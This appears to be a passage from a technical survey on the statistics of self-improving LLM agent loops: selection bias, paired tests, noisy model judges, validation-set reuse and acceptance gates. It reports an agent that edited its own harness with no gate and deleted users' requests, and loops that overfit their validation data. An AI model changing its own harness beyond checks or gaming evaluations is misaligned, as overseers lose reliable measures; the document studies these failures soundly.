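where κ_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four edits, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. The table gives the expected best score when every edit has a true rate of 50%.

| Edits | 10 tasks (%) | 40 tasks (%) | 100 tasks (%) | 400 tasks (%) |
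|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| 5 | 68 | 59 | 56 | 53 |
| 8 | 72 | 61 | 57 | 54 |
| 20 | 79 | 65 | 59 | 55 |

The best edit's measured success rate tends to exceed its true rate. This excess grows slowly as more edits are compared and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Both errors affect CE-Graph, which tests five edits on ten past failures and keeps the edit with the highest success rate. If the failed tasks succeed on 30% of reruns without any edit, as they did for gpt-5.4-mini, the best of five useless edits would score about 47% on average.

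Real edits are not all equally good, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. If the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation s and each measurement has an independent error e, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average edit is

h² = s²/(s² + e²)

For example, eight edits might have true success rates that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each edit is tested on ten tasks, the standard error e of its measured rate is about 16 points. The edit with the highest measured rate then leads the average edit by about 24 points, but its true rate is only about 2 points higher than average. With 100 tasks, e falls to 5 points and the measured lead to about 10, half of which reflects a higher true rate.

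Hu and Tang checked the model using small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. The loop chose among four rewrites on a validation set, and Hu and Tang measured the true effect on a separate set of 600 tasks that had no influence on the loop. In the first round, the only one in which the validation set had not already been used, validation scores overstated the gain from accepted rewrites by an average of 9.1 points with 16 validation tasks, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. The model predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. Its predictions for individual combinations of Qwen model and task were much less accurate, and were sometimes wrong by several points.

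The overstatement gets worse when most edits do harm. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. An edit that truly lowers the success rate by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 5 points, will appear to help 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above the true effect, and the loop accepts the harmful edit.

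### Comparing two workflows on the same tasks

The loop can reduce the noise at no extra cost by running both workflows on the same tasks. A hard task then lowers both scores, and its difficulty cancels out. Only the tasks with different outcomes carry information about which workflow is better. If q is the share of such tasks and Δ is the difference in success rate, then

SE(Δ̂) = √((q − Δ²)/n)

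Suppose the current workflow passes 60 of 100 tasks and the edited one passes 68. If the two workflows ran on different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points. If they ran on the same tasks, and the edit fixed 14 and broke 6, then q, the share of tasks whose outcome changed, is 0.20 and the standard error is 4.4 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, which is 12%, or 6% if only gains count. Even an eight-point gain on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the edit helps.

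In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming questions in a benchmark. For the difference between their scores to be statistically significant, it must be 11 percentage points if the test doesn't compare the models question by question, and 8 points if it does. Also averaging many runs of each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

The size of q for an unchanged workflow shows how noisy a comparison will be. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. A typical rerun changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Swapping the harness also changed 13%. Someone who compared two harnesses without a rerun could easily mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the harness.

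Even a significant result from a paired test can mislead if each workflow was run only once. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run over 445 tasks. In the second run, one scored 3.4 points below another, a significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Detecting a gain of five points

How many runs does a loop need before it can reliably detect an edit that adds five points? The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the edit does nothing. For a comparison on the same tasks, with k runs of each task under each workflow, the number of tasks is approximately

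n = 7.85 (τ² + 2v/k)/Δ²

The constant 7.85 comes from the two error rates. The term τ² is the variance of the edit's true effect across tasks, since an edit may help some tasks and harm others. The term v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the noise between runs of the same task. The share of outcomes that change in a rerun is 2v.

Take Liu and Han's 13% for 2v, and suppose that the true effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between tasks. For Δ = 0.05 and one run per task, n = 7.85 × (0.0225 + 0.13)/0.0025, or about 479 tasks. More runs per task give:

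| Runs per task and workflow | Tasks needed | Total runs for both workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 958 |
| 2 | 275 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 173 | 1,384 |
| 10 | 112 | 2,240 |

Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of tasks, but this takes more runs in total, and at least 71 tasks are needed however many times each is run. Without pairing, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 tasks for each workflow. These figures agree reasonably well with Liu and Han's calculation, in which 445 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, while 45 tasks give only about a 50% chance of detecting even a 13-point difference.

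Most repair loops use far fewer runs. AHE ran each of its 89 tasks twice, which under the same assumptions is only enough to reliably detect gains of about 9 points. A loop of that size can still make progress through edits with smaller effects, since accepting a five-point gain on weak evidence is often a reasonable bet, but its results can't show which of the accepted edits helped.

### Repeated runs of one task are not independent

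The calculation counts tasks and runs separately because ten runs of one task contain less information than single runs of ten tasks. For the success rate of a single workflow, n tasks with k runs each are worth about

nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Ye and colleagues retried each failure five times under different conditions and found a correlation of 0.40. Their 905 retries were therefore worth about 350 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. In 63 of the 181 failures no retry succeeded, and in 17 all five did. They calculate that a study of a seven-point gain would need between 106 and 210 tasks with failures, and they advise adding tasks before adding retries.

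The safest procedure is to average each task's runs and then compare the averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three repeats of each. Averaging left five pairs and a t statistic of 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance. Treating the 15 repeats as separate pairs would have lowered that threshold to 2.145 and could have made an inconclusive result appear significant.

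Tasks can also resemble one another. Twenty refund requests that depend on the same policy clause are partly one test repeated twenty times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore groups runs within tasks and tasks within scenarios. An analyst can account for this grouping with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing whole groups at random with replacement, recalculating the result each time, and measuring how much it varies.

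If the agent keeps a memory, even runs of different tasks depend on each other, because a chance event in an early task can change what the agent reads later. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated whole sequences of web tasks three times. On 180 tasks in the software platform GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points for an agent without memory and by 7.8 points for an agent with a memory of lessons from earlier tasks. Measuring an agent with memory therefore requires repeating the whole sequence, just as comparing repair loops requires repeating each loop in full.

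### Scoring the winner on fresh tasks

Pairing doesn't remove the upward bias that comes from picking the edit with the highest score. To avoid that bias, the loop must run both the winner and the current workflow on m tasks that weren't used to pick the winner, then report the difference in their success rates. This difference has a standard error of √((q − Δ²)/m).

The best of the eight useless edits seemed to gain 22 points on its ten tasks. On 64 fresh tasks, its expected gain is zero. If the original and edited workflows each pass half the time, independently of each other, the standard error is √(0.5/64), or about 9 points, so a single measurement could still be several points from zero.

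Hu and Tang found much the same in practice when they scored the first and current instructions on 64 fresh tasks. This took 128 runs, a tenth of the number the loop had used to test candidates. The new scores removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of five points.

An unbiased score doesn't by itself lead to better choices. Hu and Tang also tried a rule that picks the best edit on one half of the 16 validation tasks and accepts it only if it wins on the other half too. Over complete loops, this rule finished 1.6 points below accepting the highest scorer, a difference within the noise. Splitting the tasks leaves only eight for each decision, so the loop accepts fewer edits but doesn't choose among them much more accurately.

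When tasks are scarce, the loop can use the same tasks for both weighting and scoring candidates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of candidates after the search and then split a separate pool of tasks many times. In each split, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. Every task is used for both purposes, but never in the same split. The average score across splits measures how well the selection rule works across the shortlist, which is slightly different from the score of the one workflow a company will deploy.

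Fresh tasks should normally include some that the current workflow passes. If the batch contained only failures, some tasks could again pass on a rerun by chance rather than because of the edit, and the test couldn't show which passing tasks the edit breaks.

### Giving promising edits more runs

Testing eight edits ten times each spends as many runs on hopeless candidates as on promising ones. Best-arm identification, a branch of statistics, treats each candidate as a slot machine arm with an unknown payout and aims to find the best arm in few pulls. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) applied this to prompts, using a method that drops the lowest-scoring prompt in each phase. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) made the limit on runs explicit and looked for the rule most likely to find the best prompt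 within that fixed budget. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains the alternative, which is to fix the required confidence and use as few runs as possible.

Successive halving is a simple method for a fixed budget. It divides B runs equally between log₂N rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round, so in round r every surviving edit gets

B/(log₂N · N/2ʳ⁻¹)

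runs. With 80 runs and eight edits, that is about 3 runs each in the first round, 7 in the second and 14 in the third. The two finalists get 24 runs each instead of 10.

How much successive halving helps depends on the candidates. Suppose one edit succeeds 80% of the time and the other seven succeed 50% of the time. Testing each edit ten times would identify the good one about 71% of the time. Successive halving, ranking the edits in each round only on that round's runs, would identify it about 75% of the time. The improvement is small because the first cut uses only three runs per edit and eliminates the good one about one time in six. The method should help more when there are dozens of candidates and many are plainly bad.

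A loop can also stop a test early, but only with a rule that corrects for repeated looks at the data. In an early analysis of 46 tasks in the Python bug study, the repair rate was 18.6 points higher when the model had a transcript of its failure, and the difference appeared highly significant. The remaining 29 tasks showed no gain, and the final estimate was 9.4 points, which was not significant.

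*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that stays valid whenever the loop stops testing. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and, at every task where the two workflows disagree, bets half of the current total on the edit. Each win multiplies the total by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The loop accepts the edit when the total reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but after a single loss, ten wins are needed. If the edit doesn't help, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

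In tests with small Qwen models and one known improvement hidden among other edits, accepting every edit that scored higher let in three or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer runs, but that improvement was large. The 5% guarantee covers only one edit, chosen in advance, so a loop loses the guarantee if it picks the best of eight edits and then bets on the same tasks.

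### When the grader is a model

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a language model acts as the judge and passes a share a of the good runs and a share b of the bad ones. The measured success rate is then

b + (a − b)p

If the judge accepts 90% of good runs (a = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (b = 0.2), a true gain of 5 points appears as 3.5, and detecting it takes about twice as many tasks. The judge's errors also add to chance recovery. If it rejects 10% of good runs, a workflow that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks will have 6 good runs counted as failures. Most of those will appear to recover when the judge scores another good run.

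In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. Language models scored the reports between 0 and 1. GEPA read traces from 24 training tasks and chose among seven candidates on 24 validation tasks. The winning candidate's score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks, but by only 0.079 on 500 test tasks about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge.

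A rough calculation supports them. Scores on the test tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. If seven candidates were equally good, the highest of their average scores would be too high by 0.08 on average. The winner's validation score was 0.09 above its test score. The calculation treats the seven errors as independent, but all the candidates faced the same tasks, so it probably overstates how much of the gap comes from selection.

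Asking the judge several times reduces only its random errors. When Lumer and colleagues scored every report three times, results varied less between repeated searches, but the final prompts were no better on new tasks and the number of judge calls tripled. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, cancels out the judge's general strictness by comparing two models on the same task with the same judge.

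Neither remedy works if the judge favours something the edit introduced, such as longer answers or a more confident tone. More runs would then give a more precise estimate of a biased score. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a sample of human ones can reveal this bias. In the citation study, the judge of factual support agreed with a person on 80% of 45 cases, and it was too lenient in seven of the nine it got wrong. Lumer and colleagues also had a model from another company rescore 12 test tasks, and the gain was larger than under the original judges. This makes it less likely that bias in the original judges explains the gain, although 12 tasks are too few to rule it out.

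## Checking edits on validation data that is used repeatedly

An unbiased score for a winning edit requires tasks that were not used to choose it. A twenty-round loop would need twenty batches of such tasks, more than most benchmarks can supply, so loops usually reuse one validation set in every round. *Self-Harness*, from June 2026, has one of the simplest gates of this kind.

### The Self-Harness gate

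In each round, Zhang and colleagues run the current harness and every edited one on the training and validation tasks, which they call held-in and held-out. Let Δ_in and Δ_out be the changes in the number of passed runs on the training and validation tasks. The gate accepts an edit if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0

An edit succeeds on this test if it gains even one pass on either the training or the validation tasks and loses none on the other set. An edit that gains ten passes on the training tasks but loses one on the validation tasks therefore fails. If several edits succeed in the same round, the loop merges them into the next harness without first testing them together, so two edits that each helped alone could interfere with each other.

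The gate uses scores on the "held-out" tasks, so they are a validation set, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate test set. The table gives their results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with the number of validation passes calculated from the percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Training (%) | Validation (%) | Validation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 17 → 26 of 42 |
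| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | Qwen3.5 | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 10 → 16 of 42 |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 18 → 24 of 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 23 → 27 of 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5 | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 12 → 26 of 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 32 → 33 of 66 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 82 → 99 of 180 |
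| AppWorld | Qwen3.5 | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 36 → 80 of 180 |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 | 74 → 140 of 180 |

Zhang and colleagues report that every final harness improved on both sets and that no accepted harness did worse on either, which they take as support for their claim that the edits address reusable mechanisms. But the gate rejects every edit that lowers a measured score, so we would expect no declines even if the edits were useless. The improvements are better evidence, though how much better depends on their size and the number of runs.

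Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided the 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the percentages fit 43 training tasks and 21 validation tasks, each run twice. One validation run then changes the score by 2.4 points. If all 42 validation runs were independent, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard error of 10 to 11 points. The 95% intervals would be about 0 to 42 points for MiniMax's gain, −5 to 34 for Qwen's and −7 to 35 for GLM-5's. These intervals should be somewhat narrower because the harnesses were compared on the same tasks, but wider because the 42 runs cover only 21 tasks. They also don't account for the upward bias from using the same scores to accept the edits.

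The evidence from AppWorld is much stronger. GLM-5 gained 37 points there across 180 validation runs, with a standard error of about 5 points. That gain is too large to attribute to a few lucky edits, although part of it came from learning the benchmark's rule about empty answers. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5's validation gain amounted to a single run.

### How often a useless edit passes

If an edit has no effect and each Terminal-Bench run independently passes half the time, the edited harness has a 53% chance of at least matching the current one on the 86 training runs and a 54% chance on the 42 validation runs. It has about a 29% chance of doing both, and a 28% chance of passing the gate after excluding ties on both sets, which the gate rejects. A gate that required only a higher training score would accept the edit 47% of the time, so the validation tasks keep out many useless edits.

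Real tasks vary less from run to run, but the gate is no stricter on them because ties become more common, and an edit that ties on one set still passes if its score on the other rises. With Liu and Han's figure of 13% of outcomes changing on a rerun, a useless edit would pass about 31% of the time. The loop scores the current harness again in each round, so one lucky score doesn't make later edits harder to accept, and the gate would accept five or six of every twenty useless edits.

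One remedy is to require a minimum gain, or margin, from each edit. The table compares the actual gate with one that also requires five more validation passes, or about one standard error. The assumptions are still that runs are independent and that the current harness passes half of them.

| True effect of the edit | Passes the actual gate (%) | Passes with the margin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the success rate by 5 points | 10 | 2 |
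| None | 28 | 9 |
| Raises the success rate by 5 points | 55 | 23 |

The margin removes about two thirds of the useless edits but also more than half of the good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many good edits the proposer can still propose.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested margins when few good edits were left. A small Qwen model revised one prompt for six kinds of mathematics task, starting from a prompt that already scored 78%. Each decision to accept or reject an edit used 300 new tasks, and each run had 100 decisions. Without a margin, the loop accepted 120 edits across the ten runs, and 54 of them did not improve the score on a separate test set. In seven runs, the test score at some point fell more than two points below an earlier value.

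With a margin of one standard error, the loop accepted only 39 edits, 9 of them without a gain. The test score never fell that far, and the final improvement was almost the same (3.4 points instead of 3.7), probably because most of the edits the margin blocked were useless. A margin of two standard errors was too strict. It reduced the improvement to 1.3 points, and two runs accepted no edits.

### How a hidden validation set still influences edits

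A loop can accept edits that don't help if it picks the best of several noisy scores, or if it makes so many decisions that some are bound to be wrong. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish both problems from the dependence that comes from reusing validation tasks. When a loop tests every edit on the same tasks and builds later edits on the earlier results, the later edits come to depend on those tasks.

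Suppose a new instruction helps the refund agent with damaged goods but hurts it equally on late deliveries. If 12 of the 21 validation tasks happen to involve damaged goods, the instruction raises the validation score, and rerunning the tasks won't expose the problem. The gate keeps the instruction, and the next edit starts from a workflow that contains it. That edit is also more likely to pass if it favours damaged goods. After many rounds, the workflow can fit the mix of cases in the validation set, even though the proposer was never shown any of them.

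*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote among the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout records, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each check revealed very little about the holdout set, but the analyst combined the results of thousands of checks.

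Repair loops make far fewer checks, and the measured effects are smaller. In another experiment by Hamm and Zhang, the same Qwen model revised a prompt over 100 decisions with one fixed validation set. With 60 validation tasks, the measured gain was 6.8 points too high when the model could see failures from those tasks and 4.6 points too high when it couldn't. With 240 tasks, it was about one point too high in both cases. Adding tasks reduced the error more than hiding the failures did. The true gains were around 40 points, so even the largest error didn't change the overall conclusion.

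Overfitting can be much worse when the validation set is very small. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test in which a loop used the same 20 questions both to write edits and to accept them. The average gain on those questions reached 24.4 points and diverged from the gain on 100 test questions.

### What statistics can guarantee

Suppose someone writes down k candidate workflows before drawing n validation tasks and then scores each candidate on all of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the errors:

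P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential part limits the chance of a large error for one candidate, and multiplying by k covers all of them. For an overall error probability δ, the guaranteed accuracy is

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

When 100 candidates are tested on 50 tasks, every measured success rate is within 29 percentage points of its true rate, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The margin is 9 points for 500 tasks and 44 points for the 21 validation tasks in *Self-Harness*. These are worst-case guarantees, and the usual error is much smaller. The number of candidates has little effect on the margin, since going from 100 to 10,000 on 500 tasks only raises it from 9 to 11 points.

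The bound fails for a repair loop because the loop has no fixed list of candidates. Its second edit depends on the result of the first, so a different sample of tasks could have led to a different second edit. To fix the bound, we have to replace k with the number of candidates that could have appeared across all possible sequences of results.

This number depends on how much feedback the proposer receives. If it receives the exact score on 500 tasks, each decision has 501 possible outcomes, so 100 decisions allow 501^100 sequences. If it is told only whether the gate accepted the edit, each decision has two outcomes, which leaves 2^100 sequences. Limiting the number of acceptances rules out most of these. The table applies this reasoning to 100 decisions at 95% confidence. The row with five acceptances uses a formula from Hamm and Zhang.

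| What later edits can depend on | Guaranteed error, 50 tasks (points) | Guaranteed error, 500 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the list is fixed in advance | 29 | 9 |
| Accept or reject, with at most five acceptances | 57 | 18 |
| Accept or reject, without a limit | 85 | 27 |
| The exact score | No useful guarantee | 79 |

The proposer in *Self-Harness* receives summaries of earlier edits and runs in a harness that contains every accepted one, so its input shows at least which edits passed. None of these guarantees is strong enough to confirm gains of 14 or 21 points on 21 tasks.

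### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to use the same holdout set many times while controlling what each use reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers questions about the average score of a candidate as follows:

1. Compare the candidate's training score with its holdout score.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, return the training score.
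3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, using differential privacy, a technique that prevents any answer from depending much on a single record. This keeps candidates from fitting the records closely. While the budget lasts, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the true value, however the analyst picks the next candidate. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its answers could be off by up to 4 points.

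The theorem requires far more holdout tasks than agent benchmarks have. For 100 questions, an allowed error of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 1.4 million. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings. But it still had 10,000 holdout records, while Terminal-Bench-2.0 has 89 tasks.

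A repair loop would also use up the budget quickly. Thresholdout reveals little about the holdout set as long as the training score is close to the holdout score, but a proposer that reads the failed training traces will often write edits that do better on the training tasks than on other tasks. Each time the gap between the two scores exceeds the threshold, the budget shrinks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that Thresholdout can handle only a limited number of bad candidates with a holdout set of a given size.

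### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep the public rankings of machine learning competitions accurate. Competitors submit entries repeatedly and use the published scores to design the next one, much as a proposer does. If a new score beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set step η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor learns nothing about small differences.

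The guarantee covers the best score so far, which is the one that matters for a gate. After t submissions, the probability that the published best is off by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1)

A larger step hides more information but makes the published score coarser. With the best step size η and 100 submissions, the error is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be at most about 42 points on 500 tasks and 95 points on 50, which is almost no guarantee. A plain accept-or-reject gate has a tighter guarantee of 27 points on 500 tasks. The Ladder does better only with very many submissions, because its error bound grows slowly with their number. With 100,000 submissions, its bound on 500 tasks would be about 51 points, while simply counting accept-or-reject sequences would give no guarantee.

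*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks sufficient for the Ladder grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks. This number also grows in proportion to how many accounts a competitor controls. Several repair loops that share a validation set and pass their findings to one another would be like one competitor with several accounts.

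These are worst cases, and real competitors may overfit far less. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, its ranking was very close to the ordinary one because there had been little overfitting to prevent. The Ladder made a large difference only in a second test, in which a simulated competitor deliberately exploited the published scores.

The theory still suggests two simple changes to a repair loop. The loop can show the proposer only the gate's decision, and the gate can ignore gains smaller than a set margin. Both changes slow overfitting to the validation tasks, but neither makes a small validation set accurate.

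### Gates that demand more evidence over time

Sun and colleagues used the idea of counting possible histories to build a gate called REUSE. It applies McNemar's coin-toss test to the tasks on which the edited and current systems have different outcomes, and tests only for improvement. It accepts the edit only if the resulting probability is below a limit, which falls as rounds and acceptances accumulate. This keeps the chance of accepting even one useless edit over the whole run below a chosen level, such as 5%.

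The gate soon requires very strong evidence to accept an edit. Suppose the loop tests one edit per round and the gate allocates half of its 5% error allowance to the coin-toss test. An edit that breaks no tasks must then fix at least eight in the first round, and at least 36 in round 50 if three edits have already been accepted. With a validation set of 50 tasks, an edit would hardly ever meet that last requirement.

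Sun and colleagues also tested REUSE on a problem with much more data. A language model revised a program that predicts forest types from map data, with up to eight candidates per round for 200 rounds, and the gate used 2,000 validation examples. Always accepting the best improvement let through 75 useless or harmful edits across 30 runs, almost a fifth of all the edits accepted, while REUSE let through none. The final programs still improved about equally on separate test data, by 7.04 and 7.02 points. With 2,000 validation examples, the gain measured under the simple rule was only about 0.4 points too high.

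The bad acceptances therefore did little lasting harm in that experiment, and REUSE's main benefit was that each accepted change could be trusted. This is valuable when every accepted version goes straight to customers, but matters less when a team will use only the final version and can test it separately.

Hamm and Zhang found a similar limit in simulated loops with six task categories. With 100 new tasks per category at each decision, a formal guarantee required a margin of 19 points, and the gate accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. Loops with a guarantee made good progress only with thousands of tasks per decision.

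Less demanding gates control each decision separately. *SAGE* (2026) accepts an edit only when its wins over the current version reliably outweigh its losses. Hamm and Zhang classify *SAGE* and the betting rule in *PACE* as giving guarantees for single decisions only. They say the gate in *Self-Harness* gives no guarantee, because it has no margin and reuses its validation scores.

### Two small validation sets

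*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a search like GEPA's to improve a panel of three language-model judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. The search used 24 development examples, on which the original prompts scored 15. Two revised versions tied at 16. In one, the search had changed the sceptical judge's prompt first, and in the other, the domain expert's.

On 120 other examples, the original prompts scored 53.33%. The version with the new sceptic scored 59.17%, and the other version scored 50.83%, worse than the prompts it replaced. These two versions had tied earlier, but the 8.34-point gap is unsurprising because a score on 24 examples has a standard error of almost 10 points.

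The better version may not be a real improvement either. It corrected seven of the 120 answers and made no correct answers wrong, which would be significant for a single comparison. But Ji compared seven alternatives on these examples, and the result isn't significant after correcting for that. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. The sceptic's new prompt gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples, which is stronger evidence because the prompt had been chosen before this test.

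The other case is ReASearch, a system from *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent manages the whole search for a better prompt, including choosing the final one. For competition mathematics, it used 45 training problems and 45 validation problems, and ran each validation problem five times. After 16 candidates, a simple baseline still had one of the best validation scores. The agent submitted a new prompt that combined earlier ideas and had never been validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on the test set, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score.

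Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the validation scores. However, the "150 test examples" are 30 problems run five times each, and the gap is only four runs, which could easily be chance. A more cautious reading is that the validation scores couldn't separate the leading prompts, so a reasoned guess did about as well as picking the highest-scoring one.

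The validation scores in that project were noisy even with more data. On a question-answering benchmark with 500 validation questions, the agent's best prompt scored 4.2 points lower when the agent validated it again. ReASearch normally gives its agent only the overall validation score. When Li and colleagues also revealed the individual validation traces, the test score in mathematics fell from 52% to about 50%. This drop agrees with the theory, but it amounts to about three runs out of 150.

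### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which *Self-Harness* uses. This rule can waste runs or end too early, but the decision to stop doesn't depend on a lucky score.

Many loops instead stop when the gate no longer accepts anything. This works badly with a weak gate. If every remaining edit is useless and each has a 28% chance of passing, the chance of five rejections in a row is only 19%, so the loop will usually keep changing the workflow long after real improvements have run out. With the margin of five validation passes, that chance rises to 64%, which makes a run of rejections a more useful signal to stop.

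Several rejections in a row can also mean the gate is too strict. Hamm and Zhang describe loops that get stuck because no available edit can pass, even though the workflow could still improve. In that case, more validation runs or a smaller margin would help. If the proposer keeps repeating the same ideas, different evidence may help instead.

Another option is to limit the number of accepted edits. Each accepted edit makes the later search depend more on the validation tasks, while a rejected edit leaves the workflow unchanged and reveals relatively little about those tasks. Thresholdout's budget similarly ends the process after the training and validation scores have disagreed too many times.

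Stopping at the highest validation score favors rounds that scored well by luck. A team with enough tasks can set aside a second validation set and use it only to decide when to stop or which round's workflow to keep. This second set will stay reliable for longer because it is used for few decisions, but the team still needs a separate test set.

### Fresh validation tasks

Using new tasks for each decision removes the dependence on earlier results, even if the proposer has seen all the old tasks. For 100 decisions with 50 tasks each, this takes 5,000 tasks. That is feasible for a loop that can generate tasks automatically, as Hamm and Zhang did with mathematics problems, but usually not for one that relies on hand-written software tasks.

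Replacing the validation set only after a fixed number of acceptances uses fewer tasks. However, dividing a limited supply of tasks into small sets can weaken the guarantee. By Hamm and Zhang's formula, using one set of 500 tasks for five acceptances guarantees an error of at most 18 points over 100 decisions. Using five sets of 100 tasks, each replaced after one acceptance, raises that bound to about 28 points. The smaller sets carry less information from one acceptance to the next, but their scores are much noisier.

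Replacing the validation set is more attractive when new tasks keep arriving. A company with a refund agent could draw a new set from each month's requests, once someone has checked what the right outcomes were. It can then move the old tasks and their traces to the training set, since they no longer have to stay hidden from the proposer.

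## Tasks gained and tasks lost after a repair

An edit raises the average whenever it fixes more tasks than it breaks, so a gate that checks only the average will accept it despite the losses. *SAGE* reports that edits accepted by such a gate broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the validation tasks that the agent already solved, depending on the model and benchmark. As with any count of broken tasks, some of these may have failed the second time by chance.

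### Why an edit changes behaviour elsewhere

When a repair adds a sentence to the system prompt, the model reads it on every task, including tasks unrelated to the original failure. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a case on a code-hosting site. Two vague tasks had failed, including a request to view an example file that didn't name the file's project. GEPA then wrote a prompt that encouraged a wider search, and the average score rose. But on another task, the agent with the new prompt looked through its own projects, several menus and a search page before opening the project it needed, which was already visible on the page.

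Changes to code can do more damage. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna edited its own harness for five kinds of task. It added a step that shortened the history of long runs and was guaranteed to keep only the system prompt and the task description. In tasks with a live user, this step deleted the user's requests, so the agent repeatedly inspected its surroundings until time ran out. The loop had no gate to reject the change, and the average score fell 9.23 points below the seed's, mainly because of this step.

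Proposers are poor at predicting which tasks a repair will break. Lin and colleagues compared the proposer's written predictions in AHE with the results of the next round. The proposer had named 51.4% of the tasks that were fixed but only 11.1% of those that broke. The second figure is still about twice what random guessing would achieve. It is low partly because some tasks fail by chance on the next run, which no proposer could foresee.

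### Sixteen repaired agents

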